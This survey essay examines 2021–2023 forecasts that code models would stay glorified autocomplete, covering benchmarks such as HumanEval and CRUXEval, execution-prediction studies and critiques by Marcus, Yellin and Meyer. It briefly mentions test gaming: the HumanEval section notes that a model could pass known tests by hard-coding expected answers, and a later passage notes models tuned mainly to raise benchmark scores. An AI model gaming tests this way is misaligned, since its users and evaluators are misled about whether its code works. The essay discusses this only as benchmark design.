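# Skeptical forecasts of 2021–2023 that code models would remain sophisticated autocomplete

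## Code models in 2021–2023 and what counts as a skeptical forecast

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it generate text. A code model is a language model trained or tuned to write program code. The first code model to reach large numbers of programmers arrived in 2021 as part of GitHub Copilot. It could finish a line or draft a short function. Over the next two years, researchers, programmers and forecasters argued about whether such systems would ever do much more. Many expected code models to remain a sophisticated form of autocomplete, the editor feature that suggests how the line or function being typed might continue. They doubted that code models would match good contestants in programming competitions, fix real bugs in existing software projects, write large programs that work, or write programs without bugs.

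A skeptical forecast is a claim that code models will not reach some stated ability, either at all or by a given date. Much of what people later remembered as failed forecasting was accurate criticism of the products available at the time. Telling the two apart requires some idea of how those products worked.

### Writing code one token at a time

A code model works on tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. If a function called `add` with inputs `a` and `b` has been written as far as `return a`, most of the probability should fall on a plus sign, with a little on a comma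 or a minus sign. In this example, the software draws the plus sign, then `b`, then a line break. The basic procedure has no step for deleting a bad token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, and higher values give more varied programs.

In training, the network makes the same guess about each next token in a huge body of existing code, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of what the human author actually wrote. Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher who had helped pioneer the tuning of general language models, wrote in *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?* (2021) that a model has to learn a lot about the structure and meaning of code to guess missing symbols well. But he also wrote that the model learns to reproduce how people write on average, and that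 most public code is old and of average quality.

### Why Copilot looked like autocomplete

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, opened a technical preview of Copilot on June 29, 2021. GitHub (2021) said the tool suggested "whole lines or entire functions" as the programmer typed. The programmer wrote a function's name and a sentence about its purpose, Copilot showed the rest in grey, and the programmer pressed Tab to accept it.

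The preview's web page, GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, had a section headed "More than autocomplete", but GitHub's answers to users' questions on the same page described limits that made Copilot resemble autocomplete. Copilot did not test the code it suggested, so the code might not compile. It could hold very little context, so it clipped source files longer than a few hundred lines and used only the text immediately before the cursor. A reviewer at the technology site How-To Geek concluded in July 2021 that Copilot was, "in its present state", essentially "a glorified autocomplete", which seems a fair description of what appeared on the screen.

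Howard tried Copilot by asking for a function to pack a directory into an archive and optionally compress it. Copilot produced one that always compressed. He then had Copilot write a test for the function, and the test failed because it overlooked the parent directory in the archive's list of contents. Both faults were quick to fix, but a person had to notice them. Even GitHub measured Copilot's success in a way suited to autocomplete, by the share of suggestions that developers accepted. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reported that this share was 26% when Copilot went on general sale in 2022.

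Some of these limits belonged to the product rather than to next-token prediction, since a programmer can connect a model to a compiler. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it can read files, run commands and tests, and act on the results. Copilot in 2021 had no such loop, but people were discussing the idea. One reader of the essay *English is a terrible programming language*, written soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, objected that the fair comparison was with a model allowed to run its code and revise it until the tests passed, since people seldom write correct code on the first try either.

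### Codex and HumanEval

Copilot ran on a version of Codex, built by the AI company OpenAI. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex by taking its GPT models, with up to 12 billion adjustable parameters, and training them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories.

They measured the result with HumanEval, a benchmark they wrote that consists of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a description in English, often with an example or two, and the model has to write the body. A solution counts only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, which are automatic checks that call the function with known inputs and compare the output. Problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. Earlier benchmarks had mostly scored generated code by its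 resemblance to a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether the code works because two programs can look alike and behave differently.

Two precautions in this design recur in later disputes. The first is hidden tests, which a program's author, human or model, has not seen and so cannot pass by hard-coding the expected answers. The second is a guard against contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, and they had counted more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a popular contest site. This protection was temporary, because OpenAI published HumanEval and later training data taken from the web may well have included it.

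With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8%, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, solved none. The largest free model from Tabnine, then a leading autocomplete product, solved 2.6%. So by mid-2021 Codex could already solve problems that existing autocomplete mostly could not, even if the two looked much the same in an editor.

The model's success rate varied enormously between problems. A single attempt at writing a function succeeded 90% of the time when the function had to add one to each number in a list, 17% when it had to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% when it had to undo a simple scrambling of letters.

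Chen and colleagues acknowledged Codex's weaknesses. They wrote that a strong student who had completed an introductory course should solve more of HumanEval than Codex did. On a separate collection of contest problems, Codex solved 0.02% of the hardest tier when given one attempt at each. They also built artificial problems by chaining simple steps, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and found that each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, five more steps would cut it by a factor of 32 to 243, whereas a person who can program two such steps in a row can normally program seven. This was probably the best experimental evidence that a skeptic could cite in 2021.

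### The pass@k measure

Code models sample programs at random, so a second attempt at the same problem may succeed where the first failed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. If only k programs are generated for each problem, the estimate varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 200 programs for each problem, counted how many passed, and used that count to calculate the chance that a random selection of k of the 200 would include at least one that passed.

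There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n−c, k) ways to choose them entirely from the failures. The chance of choosing only failures is the second number divided by the first, so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, which gives a pass@1 of 0.30. For k = 5 there are 21 ways to choose five failures and 252 ways to choose any five programs; 21/252 is about 0.083, and pass@5 is about 0.92. From k = 8 upward it is exactly 1, since there are only seven failures to choose from. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83. On average it comes out too low.

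The same model thus scores 30% or 92% on the same problem depending on k, and many disagreements in these years about what code models could do were really about which k to use. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt at each and a little over 70% with a hundred, but the higher figure assumes that someone can tell which of the hundred programs is correct. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using a variant of Codex further tuned on standalone functions. The variant solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests were used to choose among 100 samples, but 44.5% when the sample was chosen by the model's average confidence in its tokens. A programmer using autocomplete has no test suite for a half-written function, and so saw results closer to the lower figure.

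Extra attempts also help less than the first-try success rate suggests. GitHub reported that Copilot could restore the deleted body of a Python function 43% of the time on the first try and 57% of the time within ten. If every try had an independent 43% chance of success on every function, ten tries would have restored 99.6% of them. Evidently some functions were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible, even with repeated tries.

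By late 2023, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) listed a freely downloadable model that scored 69.5% on HumanEval with a single attempt per problem, about what Codex had scored with a hundred. The name Codex now refers to an agent that works on many software tasks in parallel, according to a May 2025 note on OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021).

### Complaints, dated forecasts and claims of "never"

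The finding about chained steps was an observation of one model. Turning it into a forecast requires assuming that the performance of later models will decline in the same way. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made this kind of assumption explicit when DeepMind announced AlphaCode, its contest-programming system, in February 2022. Davis (2022) wrote in *A short comment on AlphaCode* that it was reasonable to expect the number of attempts needed to grow exponentially with program length, though one could not be sure without an experiment. Few of his contemporaries separated observation from assumption so clearly, and participants in the debate conflated three different statements.

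A statement that today's system cannot do something is a report, not a forecast. In June 2023 the linguist Mark Liberman asked Google's chatbot Bard for small text-processing programs. Most ran, or looked as though they should, but almost none did what he had asked. He wrote in Language Log's *LLMs as coders?* that real programming tasks involve a web of analysis, choices and context, and that large language models (LLMs) "are currently bad at every aspect of this". Later progress cannot refute that claim, because "currently" limits it to 2023. His one prediction, that these systems were "not going to replace programmers next week", was correct.

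Some skeptical forecasts set a deadline, predicting that no system will do a particular task by a given date. The best-known example comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter of May 31, 2022, that in 2029 AI "will not be able to reliably construct bug-free code" for programs longer than 10,000 lines. He later staked money on a version of this forecast. A commenter on Una_Shem's Codeforces post about AlphaCode set a much later deadline, writing "Of course not, at least not in our century" when considering whether an AI would beat the site's star competitor.

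A forecast that a kind of system can never do a task has no deadline, and it usually rests on an argument about what the technology is. In *Fallacies of AI Driven Coding*, the software developer Yegor Bugayenko (2022) called the whole direction a dead end and concluded that "ML [machine learning] will never write our code". He still expected machine learning to be useful for autocompletion, refactoring and bug fixing. He also believed that some AI would one day write code from plain-language requirements, once somebody had invented "artificial creativity".

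A single page often mixes descriptions of current limits with forecasts. The blog post *No, AI is not going to replace developers* (2023), by a fellow in an AI program at MIT, lists three "current capability limitations", including the inability to take in a codebase of tens of millions of lines at once. It then names a further obstacle, the need for an exact specification, and says this "won't change even as AIs get better". Of these claims, only the last is a forecast. Headlines blurred the distinction too. The title of Reamsnyder (2023), *ChatGPT can't write code (…yet?)*, states a current limit, but the parenthesis leaves open whether it will last.

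Predictions about employment are also a separate matter. In *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, Shore granted that AlphaCode's descendants might do real programming work but still expected that people would have to define the problems. That expectation could be right or wrong regardless of what code models can do, so it does not count for or against a forecast about their abilities.

### Four verdicts

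Present-tense reports get no score. Each forecast gets one of four verdicts, on the evidence up to December 2026.

- It failed if a system of the kind the author named has done the thing the author said it would not do, within the time the forecast covers.
- It holds so far if it has no deadline and no such system has done the thing. A dated forecast whose deadline passed before the ability arrived also belongs here, and in its case the verdict is final.
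- It is not yet due if the deadline lies ahead and the ability is still missing.
- It cannot be decided as worded if no observation would settle it.

A forecast that code models will still lack an ability in 2029 can be proved wrong before then, since an ability they have in 2026 is very unlikely to disappear by 2029, but it can't be confirmed until 2029. A forecast that they will never have the ability can be proved wrong at any time but can't be conclusively confirmed.

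The forecast should be judged by its own wording. The word "reliably" means that one lucky demonstration is not enough to refute it. "ML" includes a model trained by trial and error against tests, or one running as an agent, because both are still machine learning. A forecast only about plain next-token prediction without tools would be narrower and harder to refute with the systems of 2026.

Vague wording is the most common reason for the fourth verdict. The newsletter item *Code generation services took off in 2022* said that coding tools were not likely to replace programmers "in the near future", which has no end date. Marcus's sentence gives a date and a length in lines, but "bug-free" is hard to judge because no amount of testing can show that a long program contains no bugs. A user of the prediction market Manifold turned the sentence into a question, *In 2029, will any AI be able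 to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. He called the term "untestable" and asked instead for no more bugs than a human's version would have. A judge willing to use some discretion could settle that question. However, its standard is easier for an AI to meet than Marcus's, so a yes on Manifold would not by itself show that Marcus was wrong.

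## The view that code models only recombine code they have seen

Some skeptics explained failures like Codex's trouble with chained steps in a way that, if correct, would apply to every later code model too. They held that a language model stores fragments of its training text and statistics about which fragments go together, then writes by joining fragments without understanding them. On this view, a model can write a sorting function because thousands of people have already written one, but it should fail when a task calls for code unlike anything in its training data.

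Marcus took this view of language models in general. In Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI* (2022), he called GPT-3 "an autocomplete system that predicts next words and sentences" and denied that it understood language. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he had said that such models were really good at the knowledge that comes from "just looking at correlations". He based a prediction on this description in his letter to Elon Musk. Current techniques easily handle everyday situations, he wrote, because data on them is plentiful, and this makes the whole problem look closer to solved than it is. The techniques struggle with rare situations, where data is scarce. He was writing chiefly about Tesla's cars, whose software he described as "glorified hash-table-like lookup". (A hash table returns answers only for entries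 it has stored.) He did not rule out solving the rare cases, but thought it would take more than deep learning.

The linguist Emily Bender came to a similar conclusion from the study of meaning. New York magazine's profile of her, *YOU ARE NOT A PARROT*, retells a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, without ever seeing the islands. It then impersonates one of the speakers and manages small talk well. But when the other speaker reports a bear attack and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered bears or sticks. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings together pieces of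 its training text at random, weighted by probability, without reference to meaning. François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the machine learning library Keras, likewise described language models as stores of memorised patterns. He argued that a high score on a familiar kind of task is weak evidence of how a system will handle an unfamiliar one.

Applied to programming, the argument is that training rewards a model only for guessing the next token of existing code. Statistics about which tokens occur together are usually enough to guess well, because programmers often write the same things. Since training requires nothing more, the model learns those statistics and does not learn what the code does when it runs. It will therefore do well on tasks that resemble its training data and badly on the rest, and a bigger model will only have more to imitate. The first two steps are hard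 to dispute. The third, that the model does not learn what code does, is an empirical claim, and between 2021 and 2023 several groups ran experiments that seemed to support it.

### Asking a model what a program will output

Unlike an English sentence, a program has a precisely defined meaning, which is what it does when it runs. This suggests a simple test: give a model a function and an input, and ask for the output. Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google ran this test on a general language model with 137 billion parameters in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). They first wrote a benchmark of 974 short Python problems for entry-level programmers, and the model solved 59.6% of those it was tested on when allowed 80 attempts at each. They then gave the model correct solutions and asked what these would return.

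The model predicted the correct output for a given input 16.4% of the time when shown only the code. It scored 27.2% when shown two examples of other inputs with their outputs but no code, and adding the code to those examples raised the score to only 28.8%. The code, unlike the examples, fully determines the output, so anyone able to follow it should have gained far more from seeing it. Further training on this task raised the code-only score to 20.8%.

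The model's mistakes in writing programs also supported this view. When asked to reverse only the vowels in a string, it wrote a program that found all the vowels. When asked for the largest number that a list of digits could form, it wrote one that returned the largest number in the list. In both cases, the model had solved a more common exercise with similar keywords.

Austin and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest form of the recombination view, that the model copies whole answers. The solutions to their benchmark problems overlapped little with the training data, and programs that passed the tests in the prompt tended to pass unseen tests. The output test was also harsh, because the model had to answer without first writing out intermediate steps.

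### Swapped names and shifted indexes

Python lets a programmer reassign the names of built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures length and `len` prints. The line is odd, but a person who reads it can adjust. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a swap of this kind above each. They prepared two versions of each function's body, the original, which was now wrong, and one with the two names exchanged to match the swap. They then computed which version each model assigned a higher probability to.

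Every model tested from OpenAI, Meta, Salesforce and Google assigned a higher probability to the wrong version every time. In the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, this preference was stronger in larger models, while in most of the families trained on code, size made little difference. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. OpenAI's models chose correctly less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's 10–18%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. This second test addresses the objection that a model's probabilities are guesses about what people write, and almost nobody writes such functions. They concluded that the models relied on shallow correlations between words and that scale alone would not fix this.

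A gentler change to Python gave a more mixed result. Python numbers list items from zero, while some languages, such as R and MATLAB, number them from one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on HumanEval problems in ThonPy, an invented language that matched Python except that it counted from one. On the 53 problems where the change mattered, GPT-4's first-attempt success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Its accuracy at predicting outputs with step-by-step reasoning fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. Misunderstanding the new numbering explains little of these drops, because GPT-4 answered 90.9% of simple check questions correctly, such as which letter is number 4 in "qrstu".

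The large drop shows that much of GPT-4's skill depended on familiar conditions. But the score of 40.5% is hard to explain if the model could only recite. Wu and colleagues had picked those 53 problems because the standard solution fails when lists start at one. A model that reproduced standard solutions would have scored close to zero, apart from cases where it recalled a solution that avoided indexing. Models that did better in ordinary Python also did better in ThonPy. In the same study, GPT-4's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues answered the question in their title by saying that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

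### Looking inside a network

All these experiments measure only a model's answers. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked instead for traces of a program's meaning in the numbers a network computes internally. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program of six to ten commands that turned each starting grid into its result. The model learned only by predicting the next token, and the texts contained no grids from partway through a program. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new tasks.

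Jin and Rinard trained probes to test whether the model kept track of the robot as it wrote. A probe is a small classifier that receives only the network's internal numbers. These probes were trained to predict how far the robot had moved, which way it faced and whether an obstacle blocked it. The best probe's average score was 82.3%, and in the second half of training the probes' scores rose along with the model's success at writing programs.

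Jin and Rinard tested whether the network merely stored the list of commands and the probe had learned to carry them out. They trained new probes to report the robot's state under altered rules, which gave the commands different meanings. If the network had stored only the commands, the new probes would have done as well as the originals, but they did worse.

This is good evidence against the general claim that next-token training can't produce any representation of what a program does, but much weaker evidence about commercial models. The Karel programs had no loops or conditions, and there was only weak evidence that the model anticipated the robot's next moves. The best probe scored 79.2% on the state one command ahead, below the 83.9% that repeating the current state would have scored. The training texts also paired programs with their results, and a follower of Bender and Koller could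 fairly call that more than bare text. Public code also contains such pairs, though, because programmers publish tests that list inputs beside the expected outputs.

### Execution prediction since 2024

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) made output prediction a standard benchmark with *CRUXEval*. They had a model generate many small Python functions and kept 800, each 3 to 13 lines long, that a good programmer should be able to work through in about a minute without notes. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly, or 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Some of its errors were elementary. For example, one function removes any "a"s at the end of a string, then any "e"s at the end. Because "xxxxaaee" doesn't end in "a", the function removes only the two "e"s and returns "xxxxaa", but GPT-4 answered "xxxx".

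Gu and colleagues' results also supported the suspicion that some models had learned little beyond how to pass benchmarks. WizardCoder, a version of Meta's Code Llama tuned on material derived from OpenAI's models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for the original, but was no better than the original at predicting what programs do.

Ordinary training on code does seem to help, however. Meta made Code Llama by training its general model Llama 2 further on code. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports that on 200 CRUXEval functions, a Llama 2 model with about 7 billion parameters scored 17.5% and the Code Llama model of similar size scored 36.5%. Larger and newer models have scored much higher. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok-4 scored 85.6% on CRUXEval, though only 55.3% on PythonSaga, a set of more complex programs.

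The most demanding of these tests, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026), asked seven model configurations to predict the results of 371 programs without running them. Most of the programs were solutions to hard contest problems. Each had one input that led to a short run and one that led to a longer run. In one case, the short run went through a loop 5 times and the long run 1,002 times. The models also had to predict the values of several variables at set points in the long run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning mode on, scored highest.

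| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 93.0% |
| Final output, long run | 77.0% |
| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% |

Models may have seen some of these contest programs in training, but the questions about variables in the middle of a run would be hard to answer from memory. The claim that code models would not learn what code does, if read as a forecast about all later models, has therefore failed for short runs of real programs. The models were much less reliable over long runs. On 120 questions about one complicated routine from a network-analysis library, the best of seven configurations answered 6 correctly and the other six answered none.

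Predicting what code does without running it may also matter less for practical programming than the early experiments suggested. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta added step-by-step records of running Python programs to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's CRUXEval score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its success rate at fixing real bugs on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. A programmer who wants to know what a function returns usually runs it, and an agent can do the same. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore judged in *Codoku* that output prediction was no longer suitable for testing agents, though still valuable for testing models without tools.

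Their replacement is closer to the kind of task Chollet and Marcus were asking for, one that nobody has seen before. A generator writes a new program and blanks out many of its variable names, constants and operators. The solver must fill the blanks so that the program takes a stated path through its branches and loops and returns a stated value. A toy puzzle with eight blanks has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are valid. Five leading models, free to use any tools, solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best solved 54% of the large ones. The models could not have memorised these solutions, because the programs did not exist when the models were trained. But the results are also consistent with the older complaint that models become unreliable on unfamiliar material.

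### Does next-token training set a ceiling?

The recombination argument is an inference from how a model learned to what it can do. The essay *against llm reductionism* objects that phrases such as "just autocomplete" are partly true but also imply claims that need separate evidence, for instance that a model can only memorise.

Next-token training rewards computation wherever computation predicts the text better than recall. Suppose a training file contains the line `assert f("xxxxaaee") == "xxxxaa"`, which tests the function described above. To predict the text after the equals signs, a model has to produce the function's result. It can recall the result if it has seen the line before, but for the many such lines it has not seen, the surest way to predict correctly is to work out what `f` does. Training does not guarantee that a network will learn to do this, so Austin and colleagues' poor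 results are compatible with Jin and Rinard's good ones.

A model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it cannot follow an arbitrarily long loop before it produces the first token of its answer. Writing out intermediate results loosens this limit, because each result becomes part of the input for the next step. In the October 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% of all questions correctly with reasoning on and 25.2% with reasoning at its lowest setting. However, errors can compound over a long chain of steps.

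The quality of the training text does not set a firm limit on a model's ability either. Howard had worried that Copilot reproduced average code, a reasonable expectation of a system that only imitates. But Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher, argued in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that human performance on a task is not an upper bound on a model's performance. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a test suite. "Trained to predict the next token" is therefore an incomplete description of the code models of 2026.

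The word "recombine" is also ambiguous. Every Python program recombines the same few dozen keywords and operators, so if those are the fragments, the view applies equally to human programmers and yields no predictions. The view is testable if the fragments are whole functions or familiar blocks of code, but GPT-4's successes in ThonPy already counted against that version in 2023.

Some versions of the view make no prediction, so no test result could count against them. In *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who debated Marcus in 2022, understood Marcus to mean that even a model that answered every reasoning question correctly would be doing something like using a giant lookup table. Alexander himself thought that people don't have tidy models of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. In *What does it mean when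 an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that Alexander's point about steadily improving models was true as far as it went.

### Marcus's reply: the credit belongs to symbolic tools

By 2026 Marcus had a different answer to the progress of code models. In April, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, he called the agent the biggest advance in AI since the LLM, in an article titled *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He attributed its success to its being "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with software that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. His main evidence was a 3,167-line piece of the program, largely a single if-then conditional with 486 branch points. He also counted running code as symbolic AI, so by his definition any model that executes a program is neurosymbolic. On X, he listed 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic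 code, and declared that everything he had said since 2001 had been vindicated.

He had argued for combining the two approaches for 25 years, so he did not invent this position after the fact. The Hacker News user darawk quotes an older promise of his to admit he was wrong if a future GPT with "no extra bells and whistles, just bigger" could understand whole novels and films.

Even so, the reply is no defense of his forecast about long programs. In his letter to Musk, he predicted what "AI" would not be able to do in 2029, and a network with a compiler attached is AI. If such a system writes the programs he described, the forecast fails, regardless of how much each part contributed.

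The theory holds up better, but only partly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) places arguments of this kind in a long-running dispute over whether neural networks can serve as models of the mind. Connectionists think that networks can learn to reason without built-in symbolic rules, and they have a good answer to Marcus. Compilers, command lines and if-then conditionals existed for decades, but nobody managed to combine them into a system that wrote software from a request in plain English. The new component is the neural network, which chooses the commands, writes the code and interprets the error messages. Human programmers also depend on compilers, and we don't usually attribute their skill to the compiler.

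Two of the 2026 experiments help separate what the networks contribute from what their tools contribute. Li and colleagues ran all five models in the same agent software with the same tools, and success rates on small puzzles still ranged from 39% to 77%. That difference must come from the networks, although the experiment doesn't show whether size or training method was responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on short runs without any tools, but it got 23% of the long runs wrong, and an interpreter would have got them right. Marcus's claim that a network does better with symbolic tools than without them is well supported. Counting Claude Code's if-then branches can't establish his further claim that it "isn't better because of scaling", which requires a comparison between larger and smaller networks inside the same agent.

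His narrower forecast, about a GPT-3 that is merely bigger, holds so far by default under the rules used here. The leading labs have added new training methods and tools as well as size, so there is no merely bigger GPT-3 to test it on.

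## The view that writing code is the easy part of programming

Many software engineers had doubts about code models that did not depend on how neural networks work. They thought typing out a program was a smaller part of the work than deciding what it should do, fitting it into a system that other people keep changing, and making sure it was right. On this view, a tool that only wrote code, however well, would leave most of the work undone.

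This argument mixes claims about models with claims about the job. One way to separate them is to ask whether an excellent human programmer who joined the company yesterday would get stuck on the same request. If nobody has decided how refunds should work, she would get stuck too, so that obstacle is part of the job. An obstacle that stops only the model is a limit of models, and the claim that it will last is a forecast that could prove wrong.

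### Brooks and Dijkstra

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the argument its standard form in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He distinguished accidental difficulty, which comes from tools such as a clumsy language or a slow compiler, from essential difficulty, which comes from the problem itself. A payroll program, for example, is complicated because the rules about pay are complicated. Brooks predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

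If accidental work takes up a share s of a project's time, removing all of it makes the project 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A tenfold gain requires s to be nine tenths, and if s is one half, the gain is only twofold. The same formula applies to a perfect code-writing machine, with s as the share of time spent writing code. But it assumes that the machine does not help with the remaining work, so it does not fit an agent that also writes tests or proposes designs.

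Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of the systematic study of programming, attacked the idea of programming in English in a 1978 note, "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'". He thought the strictness of programming languages, which most people consider a burden, was useful because a formal notation rules out many kinds of nonsense that English allows. He wrote that ordinary language feels natural because it lets people easily make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also suspected that machines programmable in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. Such machines now exist, but how hard they are to use remains an open question.

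### Yellin's five arguments

A month after Welsh (2023) predicted in *The End of Programming* that AI would generate even the simple programs, the same magazine published the opposite view in *The Premature Obituary of Programming*, by the computer scientist Daniel Yellin (2023). Yellin accepted that Codex and AlphaCode achieved "amazing results" but expected their effects on programming to be "more incremental than the current hype suggests". Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues (2023) list five of his arguments in *On the persistent rumors of the programmer’s imminent demise* and add some of their own.

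His first argument was that a model trained on existing code would cope badly with new machines, new programming frameworks and new kinds of problem. The argument is specific to models, since a good new hire can learn a new framework from its manual. An agent can read the manual too, so for new frameworks the premise that a model has only existing code to rely on no longer holds. Even without an agent's tools, GPT-4 solved two fifths of the problems it was given in an invented variant of Python. The forecast about "new kinds of problem" is too vague to score.

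The second argument was that the models had billions of parameters and needed so much computing power that their cost could keep them out of everyday use. They entered everyday use anyway. By early 2026, Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems.

Yellin's third argument was that generating code is worthwhile only if specifying what a program must do is much easier than writing it. He considered writing a precise and complete specification an intractable problem. The new hire would face the same difficulty, so this argument describes the job. Mohammadi and colleagues turned it into a forecast that AI could contribute only small programs or small adaptations, because a short specification is enough only if the program is small or is a variation on a familiar product. That forecast assumes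 the specification must be complete before work starts, but human programmers almost never get a complete one. They ask questions, follow the conventions of the existing code and show people a draft, and a model can do all of these to some extent.

The fourth argument was that innovation would stall if all new code came from recombining old code. This claim is more about the world's software than about what any model can do. As worded, it cannot be settled without an agreed measure of diversity.

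Finally, Yellin described large-scale programming as a social activity in which the goal changes as people discuss it, often for the better, and argued that AI-driven development did not allow for this. The description is accurate, but the objection now looks too strong, since a user can debate a draft with a chat model for as long as she likes. The model still has no information about decisions made in meetings, such as a change in what the sales department wants, unless somebody provides it.

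Yellin's article was subtitled "Why deep learning will not replace programming", according to a library record. Leaving jobs aside, it is hard to know what would refute that claim. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that enthusiasts greeted Fortran and Cobol in the 1950s as automatic programming. They quote the software engineer David Parnas, who said the phrase had always been a euphemism for a higher-level language than programmers currently had. On that definition, people who direct agents in English are still programming. Yellin also recommended combining neural networks with software engineering techniques and symbolic reasoning, and an agent that runs compilers and tests partly fits that description.

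### Meyer's binary search

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, argued in *AI Does Not Help Programmers* (2023) that a translation or a marketing brochure can be almost right and still useful, whereas "programs must be right". For example, if a customer wants to buy 100 Microsoft shares and sell 50 of Amazon's, the program must not do the reverse.

He tested GPT-4 on binary search, a method for finding a value in a sorted list. The program compares the value with the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. The method is easy to get wrong despite its simple description. For instance, a program that doesn't discard the middle item may keep picking the same one forever once two items are left.

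Meyer had once published a series of binary search programs that all looked right, but all except those in the last installments were wrong. In late May 2023 he gave ChatGPT the first one and asked only whether it was correct. ChatGPT explained the fault well and added a replacement he had not requested, which contained a new fault. When he reported this, it responded with an apology and another version. Meyer did not check that version, and objected that fixing failures one by one is a poor way to get a correct program. ChatGPT replied with a good account of loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and so help to prove that it works. In binary search, one invariant is that the value, if it is in the list, lies between the current bounds. Meyer gave up there, comparing the model to a "cocky graduate student", well read but sloppy.

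This was one conversation about one problem, with a model that could not run its own code. A few trial runs on short lists might well have exposed the faults. Meyer warned against mistaking teething problems for fundamental limits, and said that "in the current state of the technology" AI could not help write programs that have to work. That claim describes the technology in 2023, so it is not scored as a forecast.

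Meyer made one forecast, that AI would be effective for serious professional programming only if it brought about a renaissance in formal specification and verification. In Meyer (2025), he still saw unclear goals and invented answers as "overwhelming obstacles" and formal proof as the remedy. Many professional teams have since adopted agents while relying mostly on colleagues to read the code, which counts against the forecast unless "serious" excludes what those teams do.

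### Explaining a small task in English

The computer scientist Michael Littman, in *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?*, describes a pilot study that bears directly on Dijkstra's complaint. He and his collaborators recruited pairs of people online, each with a sender and a receiver. They explained a version of a simple task, computing an average, to the senders and checked that they understood it. The senders then explained the task to the receivers in their own words. When the researchers tested the receivers, it was "roughly a coin flip" whether they could do it.

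The senders had learned the task from an explanation, so it could be explained. Much of the loss presumably came from the senders' wording, though some receivers may have been bad at averages. Littman gives no sample size, and his summary mentions no chance for receivers to ask questions. The receivers were also people, and a model might fill gaps in an explanation better or worse than a person would. The pilot therefore supports the claim that people often describe even small tasks badly, but it does not measure how well models cope with bad descriptions.

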